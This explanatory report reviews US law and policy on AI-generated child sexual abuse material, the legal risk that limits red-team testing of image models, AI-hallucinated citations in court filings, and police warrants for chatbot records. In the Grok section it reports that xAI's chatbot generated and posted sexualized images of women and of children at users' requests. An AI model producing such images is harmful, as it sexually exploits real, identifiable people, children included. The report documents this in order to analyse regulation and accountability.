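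Prosecutors nevertheless charged Anderegg under the child-obscenity statute, not the main child pornography statute, as Pfefferkorn had thought they might. She had found 7,475 federal court decisions citing the main statute and only 138 citing the obscenity statute. But the obscenity statute does not require proof of a real child, and using it avoids a challenge to the untested 2003 definition.

The government alleges that Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of young children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. It charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed.

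On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Anderegg*. Judge Lee's opinion (2026) starts from *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 decision that lets people keep obscene material at home. The Supreme Court later made an exception for images of actual children. The government conceded that nobody could link Anderegg's images to an actual child, and in *Ashcroft* the Court had already rejected the government's reasons for treating virtual images the same way. Lee expressed concern about where these precedents draw the lines but wrote that "we are not free to redraw them ourselves."

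In 2024, Pfefferkorn had identified this situation, in which someone generates obscene, wholly virtual images at home, as the "closest question" about private possession. The ruling shows that existing law covers slightly less than the department thought. Anderegg may have had a right to keep the images, but the other three charges remain, and he can still go to prison for making them.

The panel was unanimous, according to *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, an account by the child-protection group PACT. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reported that one judge wrote separately that courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

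Child-safety groups want the law to treat all of these images alike. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that finds and removes such material, asks legislators to close legal loopholes, ban "nudify" apps and require AI products to be safe by design. A review of the harms, *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), cites data on financial sexual extortion of children. Among reports that identified the offender's tactics, 11% involved threats with fabricated sexual images of the child. James Silver, who led the Justice Department's computer crime section, worried about "the normalization of this", according to GZERO Media's *US Justice Department vows to bring more cases against AI-generated CSAM*.

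The extortion figures show serious harm, but those images depict real, identifiable children, whom the law already protects. Normalization is a better argument for banning wholly virtual images, but the Court rejected a very similar argument in 2002, so it would probably need a new majority to succeed. Pfefferkorn noted that only Justice Clarence Thomas remains from that Court and that the current one has been willing to overturn precedent. Malcolm (2025) opposes a wider ban, arguing from newly released data that pursuing fictional images has diverted resources from prosecuting the abuse of real children.

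### The flood of reports

American platforms must report apparent child pornography to the national tipline run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Pfefferkorn explained that platforms would not try to separate AI images from photographs, because a company that fails to report a real image risks prosecution and large fines, while one that reports a lawful image risks almost nothing. Moderators also cannot tell what a model was trained on. Keller had described the same lopsided incentives in takedown law. Pfefferkorn suggested protecting platforms that in good faith do not report an image they believe is wholly virtual, but she doubted that Congress would agree.

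The Anderegg case began when Meta reported an image to NCMEC and said it looked computer-generated. The tip led police to a man accused of sending sexual images to a child, so a report about a virtual image can be worth investigators' time.

Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025, and none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, Bloomberg revealed in January 2026. Amazon had been scanning the training data for its models and reporting apparent matches with known abuse images. It had set the scan to be over-inclusive, so many of the matches were false. Before Bloomberg's report, the increase from 67,000 reports in all of 2024 had seemed to be the predicted surge in AI-generated material, and the *New York Times* had run a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet.

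The same day, Pfefferkorn published her email to NCMEC in a CIS post, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. She blamed both Amazon and the reporting form, which has a single "Generative AI" checkbox. Companies tick it for a new AI image, a user's text request for one, or an old photograph in training data. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed form but that companies decide how much to disclose. Amazon had not included the files in its reports.

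The correction has spread slowly. In July 2026, *Position* (2026), a paper on AI safety and child protection, still described more than 440,000 reports from that half-year as reports of AI-generated material.

Pfefferkorn was right that the tipline figure was misleading, but her conclusion that there "never was a massive increase in AI-CSAM" goes further than her evidence. Without Amazon's reports, 105,000 remain for those six months, more than for the whole of 2024, though the ambiguous checkbox makes it impossible to say how many involved AI-generated images. The IWF, whose analysts look at the material itself, found 3,440 AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*.

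A Senate bill, the STOP CSAM Act, would require companies to say in each report whether AI had created or altered the content, if that information was reasonably available. A company that knowingly left it out could face a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000. Pfefferkorn discussed the provision in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*. The requirement might have prevented the confusion over Amazon, which knew it was flagging matches with existing material. It would do less about a platform that never investigates where an image came from, which could say it had no such information.

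### Schools and federal prosecutions

Pfefferkorn knew about the checkbox from a study that she, Shelby Grossman and Sunny Liu published at Stanford in May 2025. They conducted 52 interviews between mid-2024 and early 2025, including with staff at AI companies, other online services and NCMEC. Much of the study was about students who use nudify apps to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. The researchers could not establish how common this was, but it did not seem overwhelmingly frequent, and they thought schools still had time to prepare. Interviews measure prevalence poorly because many victims may tell no one.

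In *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a policy brief for HAI, Pfefferkorn (2025) recommended that states clarify whether teachers must report incidents involving students, consider defining these incidents as cyberbullying, and prioritize changing students' behavior over punishment. The images show identifiable children, so the First Amendment is unlikely to protect a student who shares one. Schools and prosecutors therefore mainly determine whether a 14-year-old faces counseling or a criminal charge.

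Pfefferkorn's next study, released in 2026 with Cyndie Demeocq of the University of Edinburgh, analyzed 71 federal criminal cases filed from 2022 to 2025. Stanford CIS featured it on its site. The sample leaves out state prosecutions and any case federal prosecutors chose not to bring, so it is better evidence of their priorities than of how common the crime is.

Some of the federal cases from those years are much simpler than Anderegg's. In August 2024, federal authorities arrested a soldier in Alaska and accused him of using a chatbot to sexualize innocent pictures of children he knew, ABC News reported. In February 2025, prosecutors indicted a Minnesota man in a case with many victims whose pictures were used in AI-generated material, according to the Star Tribune's *AI-generated images depicting child sexual abuse turning up*. Under Pfefferkorn's analysis, such cases depend on the evidence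 and raise no difficult free speech question, because the children are real.

### A safe harbor for testing

AI companies look for dangerous behavior in their models by red teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output so that they can fix the fault. This is legal for most kinds of harmful output. But producing or possessing CSAM is a crime even for a tester who means to prevent it, and the 2025 Stanford study found that this legal risk was limiting companies' tests. A company may therefore release an image model without having checked directly whether it will produce CSAM.

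Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbor that would protect testers from liability if they met stated conditions. No federal protection existed in September 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. She told the site that tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day and that the law should encourage those companies to make their models as safe as possible. In the *New York Times* in January 2026, she called for immediate hearings on the idea, according to Stanford HAI.

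Someone caught with illegal images could falsely claim to have been testing a model. One proposed safeguard is to protect only an AI company's employees and contractors, whose status is easy to check. That would leave out independent researchers, who often find faults that a company has missed or would prefer not to publicize. *Position* calls the current restrictions "ethical and necessary" but says they make it harder to develop and assess safety measures.

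Other countries have the same problem. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, found that software developers, researchers and company representatives responsible for a model may be criminally liable for CSAM that a user generates with it. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorized testers, including AI developers and child-safety organizations, check whether models can generate CSAM. Advance authorization seems better than a limit based on employment because it can include outside experts, and an offender who never applied for it could not use it as an excuse.

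### Grok and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

On Christmas Eve 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, could now edit images. Users soon asked it to undress women in photographs and pose them in bikinis, and it also made sexualized images of children and posted them on X. Some countries banned Grok, and Musk had to restrict it. Pfefferkorn commented in Tech Policy Press, in the *New York Times* article on the safe harbor and on PBS. NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* reports that 35 state attorneys general demanded that xAI remove the images, suspend the users responsible and ensure that its new safeguards did more than put the feature behind a paywall.

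Section 230 would be a weaker defense for X here than in an ordinary case about a user's post, because Grok generated the images and X did more than host them. The company could argue that users supplied the photographs and instructions, but it would have to explain why that means it did not help create the images.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Connecticut Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported in April that an Ohio man had become the first person convicted under the act. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to find copies.

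In her Techdirt article that day, Pfefferkorn called the removal rules "a recipe for rampant abuse". They set no penalty for requests made in bad faith and give the person who posted the image no right to appeal. A platform that removes a lawful image is immune, while one that leaves an unlawful image up may face action by the Federal Trade Commission. Keller had criticized Europe's erasure rules for similar faults a decade earlier. Because of the commission's current leadership, Pfefferkorn was especially worried about how the rules would affect content from queer and transgender people and sex workers.

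She also thought the law could do "a lot of good". Victims had said they feared that the images would appear whenever someone looked them up, which could cost them jobs and relationships. Speed matters more to them than it did to the people in most of Keller's examples, because an intimate image can spread widely before a platform finishes hearing both sides. That supports quick removal, but Congress could have added an appeal and a penalty for false requests while keeping the 48-hour limit.

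Pfefferkorn asked platforms to start publishing, by the end of 2026, how many requests they receive, reject and later reverse. She also wanted them to explain how they treat sexually suggestive images that the law does not cover. She noted that Grok's bikini pictures technically do not meet the law's definition of an intimate image.

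## AI errors in court and police access to chatbot records

AI systems sometimes present false content as fact, which researchers call hallucination. A chatbot used for legal research may invent court cases with plausible names and page numbers. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited such cases. Lawyers kept making the same mistake for the next two years, and Pfefferkorn wanted to know which lawyers they were.

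### Who files invented cases

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used French lawyer Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about hallucinated content. She downloaded the American entries on October 9, 2025, and kept those that involved a lawyer or paralegal. After she removed a duplicate and two misfiled entries, 114 cases remained, with orders dating from June 2023 to early October 2025. She read the orders to see which side had filed the faulty papers, then looked up the size of each firm. She sometimes had to guess that a lawyer without a proper website worked alone.

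The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, which together make up her headline figure of 90%. Only eleven firms had more than 25 lawyers, though two of those had over 1,000. The plaintiff's side filed the faulty papers in 64 cases (56%) and the defendant's side in 35 (31%). The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy and probate. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, including ChatGPT in 18 and products from Westlaw, a paid legal research service, in six.

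Pfefferkorn concluded that the typical offender is a small or solo practice that uses ChatGPT and represents a plaintiff. That accurately describes her sample, 90% of which is small firms, but it doesn't show that small firms make the mistake more often. She would also need to know what share of lawyers' court filings they make, and that figure does not appear to have been published. If they make 90% of the filings, they err as often as larger firms do, but if they make 60%, they err six times as often. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices", so much of their share of the sample may reflect how many filings they make.

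The finding about plaintiffs is a little stronger because most lawsuits have both a plaintiff and a defendant, but the two sides may not file equally often or hire the same kinds of firms. ChatGPT may lead the list only because more lawyers use it.

She left out people who represent themselves (pro se litigants), who accounted for another 160 American cases, more than lawyers did. She wrote that most people in the United States cannot afford a lawyer, so it is no wonder they turn to free or cheap AI tools.

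The database has grown quickly since then. In December 2025 it held 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 12, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, about five times as many as Pfefferkorn had counted a year earlier, and 885 involving pro se litigants. Pro se litigants' share of the combined total barely changed, rising from 58% to 60%. The database includes only decisions in which a court discusses the problem, so some of the growth may be due to judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more carefully.

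Newer models have not clearly solved the problem of hallucinated citations for people who use free tools. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models were much more accurate than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 had a hallucination rate of 6.57%, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI has released newer models since. Paid legal tools also hallucinate, at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by several of Pfefferkorn's Stanford colleagues, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

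Pfefferkorn proposed that every court make lawyers declare that they understand AI can make mistakes, and that every state bar require training on AI research tools. She expected some lawyers to sign and cite invented cases anyway. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for all its cases but decided against it. Judges have relied more on penalties, and Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. By Vaquill's count, the median amount American lawyers had to pay was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000.

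### California's rules for lawyers

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider moving its guidance on AI into the binding rules of professional conduct. A committee of the bar approved a first draft in March 2026. Under the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the duty of competence would require a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output". The duty of candor, which governs honesty toward a court, would require the lawyer to check that every cited authority exists and that the filing does not misstate it.

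The committee's first consultation closed in May 2026. In *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*, Pfefferkorn called the draft a good start but asked the committee to extend both duties to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. A lawyer might unwittingly offer a deepfake as evidence or fail to challenge one from the other side, and checking citations would not prevent either mistake.

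The committee revised the draft in June, but not in the way she had asked. The version that the State Bar of California then published left the candor rule unchanged, and its summary of the competence rule does not mention deepfakes. The main change to the competence rule was that lawyers would have to verify only the authorities they cite, instead of every output, and use professional judgment about the rest.

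The committee also rewrote its proposals on telling clients about AI and on entering confidential information into AI tools. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment*, had asked the committee to clarify both, but the bar credits public comments in general for the changes. Another consultation is open until January 12, 2027, according to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page, so the committee could still add language on deepfakes.

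The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026) prohibits lawyers from filing a paper that contains a citation they have not personally verified. The governor approved it on September 30, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. In *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, Carolino (2026) reports the law firm Holland & Knight's warning that this covers every citation, including those from a paralegal or an older brief. Pfefferkorn's comment was about the bar's rules, not this bill.

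Strict checking takes time from lawyers who already have too many clients. In *How California's strict AI rules threaten access to justice*, Stephens (2026) describes a public defender with 400 open files who uses AI to draft a routine motion. If the defender must examine every line, checking takes up the hour saved on drafting. A wealthy firm can bill a client for that hour, but a public defender can't. Stephens, who runs a public defender office and also works for Steno, a company that sells services to lawyers, wants the amount of checking to depend on what is at stake, with exceptions for legal aid and public defense offices.

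Stephens published this in July but was criticizing the March wording, which the committee had already softened. His objection is weaker against a duty to check only citations. A defender can confirm that a case exists much faster than they can audit a whole motion, and the client may go to prison if the motion relies on a case that doesn't exist. The legislature's rule still requires the lawyer to check the citations personally, even when a paralegal could do it well.

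He also fears that the rules would deprive people without lawyers of AI help, because they have nobody to supervise the tool. This concern is less convincing, since the rules bind lawyers, not a tenant who uses a chatbot to answer an eviction notice. That tenant needs an easy way to check citations. In another test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with search tools caught every nonexistent case but only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack official page numbers. Liu and colleagues want courts to give the public free access to the official versions of their opinions.

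### The warrant for a ChatGPT user

California's confidentiality proposals exist partly because AI companies may keep what lawyers type into chatbots. Other users' chats may be kept too, and police have begun to ask for them. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. Pfefferkorn explained the case on the CIS blog the same week in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*.

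An undercover Homeland Security agent had been chatting with the administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material, whom investigators knew only by a username. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and described some prompts and replies unrelated to the crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), one prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The government obtained a warrant that required OpenAI to find the account and identify its user. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data, and the government has arrested a suspect.

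An ordinary warrant seeks evidence about a known suspect, while a reverse warrant requires a company to identify whoever did something, such as entering a particular search or prompt. Pfefferkorn thought this one was properly limited because it specified a prompt and long replies that almost certainly matched a single account. She was more worried about later warrants that might match many people.

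Suppose someone does poison a customer at the chef's restaurant, and police ask OpenAI to name everyone in the city who asked about that poison in the previous month. The list might include the poisoner, but also a crime novelist, a nursing student and a parent whose child had eaten something in the garden.

Pfefferkorn asked whether judges would approve such requests and whether prosecutors would seek out judges who would. She also asked how far back OpenAI could search its users' chats for a phrase. The company's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", and she asked how it would apply that to a warrant matching several accounts. She questioned whether OpenAI would contest warrants about protests, abortion or immigration status, or gag orders that keep users from learning about a request, and whether its chief executive's ties to the Trump administration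 would affect its response. She also asked whether the company could redesign its systems so that it could not comply.

OpenAI reported only 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. Pfefferkorn expected the number to keep growing once investigators learned what the company could provide.

### Whether the law requires a warrant

Pfefferkorn returned to the subject in a post that grew out of a guest lecture at Harvard Law School on March 31, 2026. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that police need a warrant to get chats from an AI company. Her argument uses the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute on when the government can make a service provider hand over users' communications and records. It has three steps:

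1. Prompts and replies are the "contents" of electronic communications. The surveillance experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell had argued from the statute's history that a communication does not need a human recipient. Pfefferkorn adds that for over 20 years courts have treated a browser's exchange with a website as a communication, and that search queries have qualified as contents.
2. AI companies are providers that the statute covers. It applies to "electronic communication services", such as email companies, and to "remote computing services", such as cloud storage companies. She thinks an AI company is at least one of these and may be both.
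3. The government therefore needs a warrant to obtain the chats.

The first two steps are persuasive, but the statute alone doesn't establish the third. It lets the government obtain some stored contents without a warrant, using a subpoena or a lesser court order, if it notifies the customer. Technology companies insist on a warrant largely because of *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court decision that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, protects email. The third step therefore depends on whether the Fourth Amendment also protects chats.

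The agent's affidavit for the OpenAI warrant cites the Stored Communications Act, including its provisions on the contents of communications. Pfefferkorn suggested treating this as the government conceding her point that the act applies, but admitted that she might be reading "way too much" into it. The agent, who worked in a field office in Maine, may have copied the wording from a standard form for email warrants without consulting anyone in Washington.

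Her second example is an FBI warrant to xAI for a suspect's Grok prompts. The FBI could name the suspect, so this was not a reverse warrant. A court has sealed the warrant, so nobody outside the case knows which law it cites.

Neither example shows that the government believes it needs a warrant. OpenAI's policy is to disclose chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, so the agent had little choice, as Pfefferkorn acknowledges. xAI's policy is looser and also mentions subpoenas and court orders, so the FBI's decision to get a warrant is slightly better evidence of that belief. But a careful investigator might get a warrant without thinking it was required, to avoid having the chats excluded at trial.

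### Google's location data and the *Chatrie* decision

Google's experience shows what might happen to AI companies. Its Location History service recorded the location of a user's phone about every two minutes. Police began sending Google "geofence" warrants for data on every phone near a crime scene around the time of the crime. Pfefferkorn wrote that after Google started complying, geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

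One of them followed the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that the robber had been talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a warrant for phones within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period. Lopez (2026) writes in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* that Google searched more than 500 million accounts and found 19 in the area. The police narrowed the list in two further steps, and Google identified three people. One was Okello Chatrie, who was later convicted. The other two apparently had nothing to do with the robbery.

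On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. The government had cited the "third-party doctrine", a 1970s rule about bank records and dialed phone numbers, to argue that he lost his privacy interest by letting Google collect the data. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court answered that a user does not share location data in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see or use it. It compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even on Google's servers. It also rejected the argument that a short period of tracking doesn't count. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

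The ruling is about location, but its reasoning also helps chatbot users. NACDL, the criminal defense lawyers' association that litigated the case, argues in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that prompts reveal as much about private life as search queries do and deserve the same protection. Before the ruling, Colorado's supreme court had held that search queries are private, while Pennsylvania's had held that they are not.

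The government's best reply may be that a chatbot user, unlike a person carrying a phone, wants the company's system to read and use what they type. But people also expect Google's systems to process their email, and the Court still treated email as private. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, panelists cautioned that the answer could depend on how a particular chatbot collects, stores and shares users' messages.

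The Court did not decide whether the geofence warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled the warrant unconstitutional. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) lists reverse searches of AI prompts among the open questions. Pfefferkorn had predicted in the spring that *Chatrie* would not settle the matter for AI. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no binding federal decision on reverse warrants for chats.

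Laperruque and Ringrose describe one possible test, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested at the hearing. A geofence warrant would be valid if police had good reason to think that everyone inside the area was either a suspect or a witness. Police would find this test much harder to meet when seeking chatbot prompts, because a novelist who asked about a poison is not a witness in the way that someone standing near a robbery may be.

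### The case for police access

Investigators have used chatbot conversations in cases of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism. In a prosecution over the Palisades Fire near Los Angeles, the government alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. A reverse warrant can also identify a suspect when police have no other lead, as one did in Virginia. Lopez criticizes these warrants but acknowledges that police have used them and similar tools to find kidnappers and people who took part in the January 6 riot. She thinks courts will probably allow them to some extent.

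This argument is strong for warrants like the one for the Holmes prompt, where the crime was serious and the search was almost certain to find one person, but weaker for broad searches. Lopez reports that Google objected to 3,000 geofence warrants as too broad, and that police did not follow up on 2,500 of them. Judges had signed all 3,000. She adds that judges usually consider whether a search was reasonable only when a defendant tries to exclude the evidence, so they see the searches that found a suspect and rarely hear from innocent people whose data police also obtained.

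For these reasons, Pfefferkorn wants AI companies to refuse overbroad requests without waiting for the courts. Google eventually went further by moving location data onto users' own devices, so it had none to give the police. AI companies may be reluctant to do the same, because a chatbot is more helpful when it remembers more about its user. Remembering more also gives the company a fuller record of that person's life.

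Legislators could set limits instead. Utah already requires a warrant for geofence data in most cases and restricts warrants for search terms, according to Lopez. A bipartisan bill in the US Senate would stop police from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In November 2025, Jennifer King, a privacy researcher and CIS affiliate, testified about chatbot privacy to the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Stanford CIS lists her testimony among its publications, not its blog posts.
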